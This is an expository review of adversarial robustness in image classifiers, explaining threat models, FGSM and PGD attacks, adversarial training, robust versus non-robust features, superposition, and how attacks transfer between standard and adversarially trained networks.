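# Adversarial robustness as an attack-specific property

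## What does it mean that an attack fools one network and not the other?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, although a person would still see the same object. Researchers first reported such changes for deep neural networks in 2013, and many have since worked on training networks to withstand them. They call a network that does so "adversarially robust", meaning that it is robust to a stated set of changes, up to a stated size. That may tell us little about how the network handles changes outside the set.

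RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, lists two networks with the same architecture, a convolutional network called WideResNet-28-10. Both classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as "deer" and "truck". One is a standard network, trained on ordinary data with no defence against attacks. It labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained the other network on images that they attacked anew throughout training. It labels 92.44% of clean images correctly, and 67.31% under attack with the same limit. The attack in both cases is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the field uses as a common benchmark.

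Even the robust network's accuracy falls by about 25 percentage points under AutoAttack, so the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one on about a quarter of all test images.

The two networks also differ in more than their exposure to attacks. Wang and colleagues added 20 million synthetic images, generated with a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into pictures), and trained for 2,400 passes. The extra images raise the score, but the effect appears without them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images with no synthetic ones added, and their network, a slightly deeper WideResNet, scores 44.04% under AutoAttack on the leaderboard.

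The robust network in this pair has only 2.34 points lower clean accuracy than the standard one. Measured against the published 96.0% for a standard WideResNet-28-10, the gap is about 3.6 points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's robust networks with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found an average gap of 7.59 points across 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks.

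### What the attacker may change

Spammers had been evading simpler classifiers for years by padding their emails with innocuous words, but the term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy's group took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network give that label. This worked for every image they tried, on several networks, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

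The damage from an adversarial perturbation comes much more from its direction than from its size. On one small network for handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, caused an error on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

In most later work, researchers fix the size in advance and ask whether any perturbation of that size causes an error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, defines success for an image x with correct label y and a set Δ of perturbations that the attacker may use. A perturbation δ succeeds if it belongs to Δ and the network gives x + δ some label other than y. The altered image x + δ is then an adversarial example.

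To say which perturbations belong to Δ, one needs a measure of size, called a norm. Three are in common use. Take a perturbation that changes three pixel values by +2, −1 and +2:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, here √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 5.

The budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. For the pair above it is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change all of them, each by up to 8/255.

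Changing the norm changes which images are permitted, not just the units. If an attacker changes every value by the full ℓ∞ allowance, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 allowed in the leaderboard's separate ℓ2 contest. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could shift a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so neither set of permitted images contains the other. Croce and colleagues took both budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the image's true class should stay the same.

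The budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody could disprove a claim of robustness without one. The threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. If researchers claim that a defence is robust to ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attacker who succeeds with another kind of change has learned something useful but has not disproved the claim.

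In the attacks on the two WideResNets, the attacker wants any wrong label (a "targeted" attacker would want a particular one) and may change each value by up to 8/255. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, which makes this a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered images on one network, the source, and uses them unchanged on another, the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) gives the usual motive, which is that the attacker cannot see inside the target and so trains or downloads a substitute and works on that.

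### Computing the attack

Training a network means adjusting its weights, θ, to lower the loss, L(θ, x, y). The loss is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y for image x. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. For each colour value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.

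Szegedy's search was too slow to repeat inside a training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is exactly zero) and discards its magnitude. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, each colour value has its own limit, and changing one value less doesn't allow another to change more. An attacker who relies on the gradient should therefore change every value by the full limit, in whichever direction raises the loss, so the magnitudes aren't needed. This gives exactly the worst permitted perturbation for a linear classifier with two classes, but only a guess at it for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

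Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image. Typical settings have changed little in years. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, uses ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

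An invented image of three grey pixels illustrates one step of the attack. The budget is 8 and the step size is 2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The attack is already under way, so the current values differ from the clean ones.

| Pixel | Clean value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | Permitted range | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 107 | +0.30 | 109 | 92 to 108 | 108 |
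| 2 | 200 | 197 | −0.02 | 195 | 192 to 208 | 195 |
| 3 | 250 | 254 | +1.10 | 256 | 242 to 255 | 255 |

All three pixels move by 2, although the third gradient is 55 times as large as the second. The projection then lowers the first pixel from 109 to 108 to stay within the budget, and lowers the third to 255, the maximum brightness. The second keeps its new value.

Suppose all three gradients had been positive at the clean image. FGSM would have raised all three pixels at once, to 108, 208 and 255, and stopped. PGD has since reached a point where raising the second pixel lowers the loss, so it lowers that pixel instead.

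### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this procedure inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to clean images and half to FGSM images, which they recomputed continually so that the attack kept up with the changing network. Mądry and colleagues then wrote the aim as a single expression:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

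In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for a given network and image. The outer minimum is over the weights, which the trainer chooses to make that worst-case loss low on average over the data (the E stands for this average). In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs a few PGD steps on each image against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's group used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. The robust network in the opening pair was trained with a variant called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

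Robustness depends a good deal on how well the inner search finds adversarial images during training. Mądry's group found that with a large perturbation budget, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle those images but showed no robustness to PGD.

If the inner maximum in the expression is low enough for an image, no perturbation in Δ can fool the network on that image, however it is computed. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, and PGD finds a perturbation with high loss that may not be the highest. Mądry's group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated worse cases could exist. The conjecture has held up rather well for their own CIFAR-10 network. They reported 45.8%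 accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, and the leaderboard's figure under AutoAttack, which came years later, is 44.04%.

The guarantee covers only the perturbations in Δ, the set the trainer chooses to maximize over. The network learns to withstand these, and nothing in the training objective rewards it for withstanding any others.

### Two meanings of "the attack fails"

"The attack fools the standard network and fails against the robust one" is ambiguous, because "attack" can mean a batch of finished images or the procedure that produced them. Write S for the standard network, R for the robust one, and A(S, x) for the perturbation that a procedure such as PGD computes on S for the image x. The sentence can then make either of two claims about R:

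- **The transferred attack fails:** R(x + A(S, x)) = y. Someone computes the altered images on the standard network and shows them, unchanged, to the robust network, which labels them correctly.
- **The fresh attack fails:** R(x + A(R, x)) = y. Someone runs the same procedure again from the beginning, this time with the robust network's own gradients, and the robust network still answers correctly.

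For the leaderboard, AutoAttack ran separately on each network, so the images that brought the standard network down to 0.0% are different from those on which the robust network scored 67.31%. The leaderboard does not report how the robust network would do on the standard network's images.

A network can resist an attack computed on another network and still be much less accurate when the attack is computed on itself. Mądry and colleagues tested both cases on one robust network, which labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. When they altered the images using seven PGD steps on a copy of the network trained only on ordinary images, the robust network's accuracy fell by 1.3 points, to 86.0%. When they ran seven PGD steps on the robust network itself, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. Testing only the transferred attack would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

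Which of the two claims matters more depends on the attacker. An attacker without access to the weights may have to rely on transferred images, while one who can download them will run a fresh attack. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has the weights, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to attackers who know less, but that the reverse does not hold.

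That implication holds for an ideal white-box attacker, who could always use the transferred image if it worked better. Real attacks do not do this, and they can miss perturbations that exist. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images computed on the network itself, but 19.6% of those computed on the original, undefended network. So for at least 1.7% of the test images, a successful perturbation existed within the budget, but the attack computed on the trained network did not find it.

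*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning withstood direct gradient attacks comparatively well, but adversarial images computed on conventionally trained networks pushed their accuracy below 10% in most cases.

Neither claim implies the other in practice, so anyone who reports a failed attack has to say which network supplied the gradients. A third, stronger claim is that R(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ, meaning no adversarial example exists within the budget. Failed attacks of either sort are evidence for this claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attacker searched. Establishing the claim takes a mathematical proof about the network, known as certified robustness.

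## Why does the same small change flip the standard network and leave the robust one unmoved?

In a simple enough problem, one can write down the worst permitted perturbation instead of searching for it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses such a problem to show how two classifiers can respond very differently to the same small change. The version below has the same structure as the paper's problem, with numbers filled in.

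Each example has 10,001 features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Each of the 10,000 weak features is 0.03y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03y but divides the standard deviation of the noise by √10,000, or 100, to 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise goes more than three standard deviations against the label, which happens in 0.13% of examples. So a classifier that outputs the sign of the average is 99.87% accurate, compared with 95% for the sign of the strong feature.

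An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 now shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label:

| | Average of the weak features | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.03y, give or take 0.01 | y (95%) or −y (5%) |
| Clean accuracy | 99.87% | 95% |
| Value after the shift | −0.03y, give or take 0.01 | 0.94y (95%) or −1.06y (5%) |
| Accuracy after the shift | 0.13% | 95% |

The average of the weak features and the strong feature both move by exactly 0.06. The average was typically 0.03 from zero, so it ends up equally far on the other side. The strong feature was 1 from zero, so the shift barely changes it. No individual weak feature looks odd afterwards, because 0.06 is tiny compared with its noise.

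The attack works because all 10,000 shifts point the same way. If the attacker chose each direction by tossing a coin, the shifts would mostly cancel, the average would typically move by 0.0006, and the accuracy would hardly change. The ranking of the two classifiers also depends on the norm, and reverses under an ℓ2 budget of 1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier here can combine the standard classifier's clean accuracy with the robust one's accuracy under attack. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the opposite class. The strong feature and the weak ones disagree in about 5% of clean examples, where the weak features are right, and in about 95% of attacked examples, where the strong feature is right. A classifier can't tell these two situations apart, so it must trust either the strong feature or the weak ones in both. A classifier with a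 clean error rate of δ therefore has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack (19 being 95 divided by 5). At 99% clean accuracy the ceiling is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

The training objective determines which classifier results. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly more informative (a mean of at least 0.04 in this example), a linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss exceeds 99% accuracy on clean inputs but falls below 1% under attack. A linear classifier trained on the adversarial loss gets 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

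### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs have much the same structure. By a feature they mean any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, they call a feature useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. The feature is robust if the agreement survives the attacker's best effort:

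E[ min over δ ∈ Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature is "non-robust" if it fails this test. In the toy problem, the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 on clean data and −0.95 under attack, while the strong feature's usefulness drops only from 0.90 to 0.84. The average is therefore more useful on clean data, and ordinary training rewards only that usefulness. The definition also depends on Δ, so a feature is robust only with respect to a particular norm and budget.

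To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For each training image, they picked a wrong class, added a small perturbation that made a standard network choose that class, and labelled the image with it. A picture of a dog, for example, might get an invisible perturbation and the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pairs in the ordinary way and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

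The new network learned something useful about cats, which it should not have done if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network. When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, it labelled 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%.

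In this experiment, a perturbation toward "cat" may leak faint traces of robust features, and the new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version.

A second version of the experiment is harder to explain that way. Ilyas and colleagues relabeled each class as a fixed other class, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "frog". A network that learned only from visible content would classify clean images of dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet. For faint traces of visible frog features to explain these scores, they would have had to influence training more than the clearly visible dogs did.

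In the reverse experiment, the researchers altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images, without any attacks, produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network, the resulting network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. So the features a network learns to rely on depend on the data as well as the training method.

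### Perturbations that carry no features

Some adversarial perturbations work differently. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the network's loss for the wrong class. Nakkiran added a second term, the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class, so that each perturbation had to fool the chosen network while the other ten still classified the input correctly.

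With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these perturbations still fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But a freshly trained network that wasn't used to construct them gave the attacker's label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label to the next class. A network trained on the new perturbations labelled 2.5% of clean test images correctly and gave 75.9% the next class's label, as expected if it had learned the visible content and ignored the perturbations. With ordinary PGD perturbations, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Nakkiran's replication therefore shows the effect that Ilyas and colleagues found, but at this budget the visible content had more influence than the perturbations. The original experiment's 43.7% accuracy came from a different attack, with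 an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

A second construction removes all non-robust features from the data. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can tell the two apart under perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorizing wrong labels.

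Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the other causes would therefore not eliminate adversarial examples. They added that the failure to transfer fits their account, because two networks should share a weakness only if both learned it from the data. I think the reply successfully defends the claim that non-robust features exist. But it does not establish how much of an ordinary network's weakness comes from them, and the answer evidently depends on how one looks for the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that robustness evaluations should separate adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from those that do not. It proposes a metric, based on an ensemble of networks, for how far a perturbation manipulates these features.

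Adversarial training does not require distinguishing perturbations that exploit a real pattern in the data from those that exploit an accident of one network's weights, because the inner maximization covers every perturbation in Δ.

### Margins and gradients

We can also describe the difference in terms of distance rather than features. Let g(x) be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network's answer is right as long as g is positive. The margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that reduces g to zero, so an attack with a budget of ε can succeed only if the margin is no larger than ε.

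If g is close to linear around the image, a perturbation of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm can lower it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. This gives an estimate of the margin:

margin ≈ g(x) / ‖∇ₓg(x)‖₁

A network's margin can be very small even when its gradient entries are small, because there are many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to 8/255 can reduce the lead by about 96 times the average absolute gradient entry. If the lead is 5, an average entry of 0.052 is enough to erase it.

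Adversarial training acts on each part of this estimate. For a small budget, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so training reduces both the loss and its sensitivity to the image. A smaller gradient alone doesn't make the network more robust, because halving every score halves both the gradient of g and the lead, and no answer changes. Training has to increase the lead relative to the gradient.

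The estimate also assumes local linearity, which means that the gradient stays about the same throughout the budget. But a network can have a small gradient at the image and a steep rise in loss a short distance away. FGSM misses such a rise, which may be why the networks that Mądry's group trained with FGSM failed against PGD. Training on PGD images penalizes the rise whenever the attack finds it, which pushes the network toward a loss that changes slowly and predictably over the whole budget.

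These effects follow from the training objective. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) provides some direct evidence on distances inside a network. In an ordinary network, each unit switches on or off depending on its input, but the boundary between on and off is a complicated surface in the space of images. Rao and colleagues used an architecture in which each boundary is a flat plane, which let them measure how far each image lies from it. In networks trained with PGD on two sets of small greyscale images, the planes were generally farther from the data than in standard networks, and attacks flipped fewer units. These planes are boundaries inside the network, not the final boundary between classes, and the distances may differ in a large convolutional network.

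Adversarial training also changes the gradient's direction. Ilyas and colleagues derived this for two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and an attacker who can change the input only by a limited ℓ2 distance. In an invented example with two independent features, the first has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a variance of 1. The second has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a variance of 0.0025, so it differs little between the classes but is very consistent within each class.

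The best classifier for clean data weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. In the formula that Ilyas and colleagues derived, adversarial training keeps the means and inflates the variances, and small variances grow proportionally much more. At one setting of the attacker's strength (λ = 4 in their notation), the variances become 1.46 and 0.28:

| | Standard classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
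|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first feature | 1 | 0.69 |
| Weight on the second feature | 40 | 0.36 |
| ℓ2 distance from a class's centre to the boundary | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 85.4% |

The standard classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, where the classes are only 0.2 apart. After adversarial training, the gradient points mostly along the first feature, where they are 2 apart. An attacker then has to push an example much of the way toward the other class to change the answer. The same change in weights also lowers clean accuracy.

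### Where in the network the difference arises

Convolutional networks detect edges and textures in their early layers and combine them into objects in the later ones. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) tested whether a standard network could be made robust by retraining only the layers that make the final decision, or only other layers. They divided each of four convolutional networks into six blocks. Starting from a standard network, they reset some of the blocks and retrained them on PGD images while keeping the rest frozen. They also did the reverse, starting from a robust network and retraining some of its blocks on clean images.

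On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only when their early layers were adversarially trained. Retraining the late layers alone did not make them robust. Retraining just the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. In a layer-by-layer test on ResNet18, the first layer contributed most, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers.

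The standard network probably flips because its frozen early layers turn the small change in the pixels into a large change in their outputs, which the later layers then take as input. Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the outputs of successive blocks of a standard network for clean and attacked images. The two distributions differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions largely coincided.

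The claim about early layers is weaker for larger images. On ImageNet, the middle blocks also mattered a good deal, and the researchers tested only one architecture, trained with a single-step attack that takes less compute. They measured robustness with a 200-step PGD attack from one starting point and acknowledged that stronger attacks exist, but this one is probably good enough for comparing layers.

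The findings from the plots and the relabelling experiment can both be true of the same perturbation, although they seem at first to conflict. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that attacks on standard networks produce internal patterns that clean images never produce, while Ilyas and colleagues found that the perturbations contain patterns that help to classify clean images. Nakkiran describes an ordinary PGD step as having two components, one that resembles a change between real images and one that doesn't. In his construction, he tried to keep only the second.

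### Features that share directions

Recent work has looked for an explanation in how networks store information. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 500 dimensions can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 2,000 features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading out one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

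Suppose the direction for "truck" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. An ordinary image that activates one of these features at its full strength of 1 adds only 0.1 to the truck score. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 each adds 0.5. The small changes add up because the attacker coordinates them, as with the weak features in the toy problem.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that the vulnerability of very small networks rose and fell with the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains in practice, because some good theories of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

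Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions, they showed that more superposition made the networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, proposing that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they combine real features that interfere with the target.

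The evidence is weaker for real networks such as ResNet18, because nobody can yet directly set or measure how much superposition they contain. Gorton and Lewis estimated it indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. It reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But this result would also be expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right. A network that has stopped using non-robust features has fewer features to store, so superposition could fall as a by-product of robustness even if it did not cause the original vulnerability.

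Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more directly. They designed a task in which they could compute an input's true class after any perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between the class directions (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

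Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class. Ilyas and colleagues instead say that whether a feature is fragile depends on the data and the attacker's budget.

It is unclear how far this extends to image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (a newer type of image network) on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, at 58.7% clean accuracy against 89.3%. Strong weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without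 any narrow layer, so the effect isn't confined to networks that have one.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The toy problem at the start of this section supports the second claim. The 19δ bound holds for every classifier, however it stores its features, so an accurate classifier on this problem is vulnerable even without superposition.

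### The cost in clean accuracy

If adversarial training makes a network give up features that are useful on clean images, its clean accuracy should fall. The size of the fall varies a lot between datasets and budgets. Besides the 7.6-point gap for CIFAR-10, Bunzel reports gaps for three other settings, and separate averages for the networks with an exact architectural match:

| Dataset and budget | Average gap, all matches | Average gap, exact matches only |
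|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 points (96 networks) | 7.9 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 points (20) | 4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 points (38) | 14.0 points (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points (30) | 8.5 points (30) |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and robust networks lose about twice as much clean accuracy on it. Perhaps finer distinctions between classes depend more on fragile features, though the comparison doesn't test that. Only two of the 184 matched networks had higher clean accuracy than their standard counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

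The theory doesn't imply that robustness reduces accuracy in every case. Tsipras and colleagues found that with very little training data, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy, particularly on handwritten digits, because it works like adding extra examples. Ilyas and colleagues describe distributions for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. In such cases, a standard network's fragile features could be removed without reducing its accuracy.

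Nobody knows how much of robust networks' accuracy loss on real photographs is unavoidable. In Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison, robust CIFAR-10 networks published in 2018 averaged 87.1% clean accuracy, while those from 2024, the most recent year on the leaderboard, averaged 91.4%. Some of that improvement may come from larger networks and extra training data, but it suggests that the early figures overstated the accuracy loss that robustness requires.

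## Does it matter which network the attack was computed on?

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. (This is not the group that trained the robust WideResNet.) They started with 500 photographs that every network in the comparison had labelled correctly, then showed each set of altered images to both networks. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of altered images that were mislabelled.

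| Attack computed on | Success against the standard network | Success against the robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 32.2% |

The 100% comes from a fresh PGD attack on the standard network, which found an adversarial example within the budget for all 500 photographs. Only two of these 500 altered images also fool the robust network.

The robust network's weakness appears only when PGD uses that network's own gradients. Under the same budget, PGD then finds a successful perturbation for 161 of the 500 images (32.2%). Testing the robust network only on attack images computed on the standard network would have given 99.6% accuracy and missed at least 159 of those failures. The true number of failures is probably higher than 161, since PGD can miss some. Photographs that several networks all label correctly are also likely to be easier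 than average.

The standard network has no robustness at this budget, yet it mislabels only 5.6% of the adversarial images computed on the robust network. Since a network with no robustness can score 94.4% against a transferred attack, a score of 99.6% against another transferred attack isn't strong evidence of robustness.

Sharing an architecture evidently doesn't make two networks vulnerable to the same images. Using attacks designed to transfer didn't change this much. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with six of them, the success rates were still only 0.6% to 2.2% from a standard network to a robust one, and 1.4% to 6.4% from a robust network to a standard one. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a similar drop for LGV, which keeps training the source network at a high learning rate and computes the attack on the resulting variants. Its success rate fell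 from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was an adversarially trained network from 2020.

### Robust sources at a larger budget

The ResNet-50 pair suggests that a robust network is a poor source for attacking a standard one. Awad and colleagues concluded the opposite. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet, then chose four small ones as sources and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. Their budget was 16/255, four times that used for the ResNet-50 pair. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and carries part of each step's direction into the next.

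They report the target's accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The robust targets were less accurate even on clean images, which matters for the comparison. The clean accuracies below are averages over the eight targets of each kind.

| Source and target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
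| Standard to standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Robust to standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Standard to robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |

Awad and colleagues call the robust-to-robust attack even stronger than the robust-to-standard one because it leaves its targets with lower accuracy. Part of that gap exists because the robust targets were already less accurate before the attack. Attacks computed on robust networks lowered accuracy by almost the same number of percentage points on both kinds of target, though the robust targets lost a larger share of their original accuracy. By either measure, these attacks did more damage than those computed on standard networks, slightly more against standard targets and much more against robust ones.

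Here too, the transferred attack makes the robust networks look stronger than they are. A fresh 20-step PGD attack with a budget of only 5/255 reduces the same eight networks' average accuracy to about 10%, compared with 48.09% in the table.

### Is the budget the reason?

In both studies, standard sources are weak against robust targets. The results differ for robust sources against standard targets, and the difference in budget is a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues also ran some tests at 16/255, with results much closer to Awad's. PGD on a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average, while PGD on the standard ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 6.2% of the time. But this robust source is a different network from the one that scored 5.6%, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the budget.

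In a much larger experiment with smaller budgets, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum tested nine attacks on 181 networks (*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). They used RobustBench's budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' error rate. The robust source is the network with median robustness in their collection.

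| Source | CIFAR-10, standard targets | CIFAR-10, robust targets | ImageNet, standard targets | ImageNet, robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Robust | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

At these budgets, an attacker does best by matching the source network to the target. Robust sources work better against robust targets, as Awad's group found, but standard sources work far better against standard targets. Djilani and colleagues also found that matching helped on ImageNet, where using robust sources against robust targets raised attack success by 6.49 points on average.

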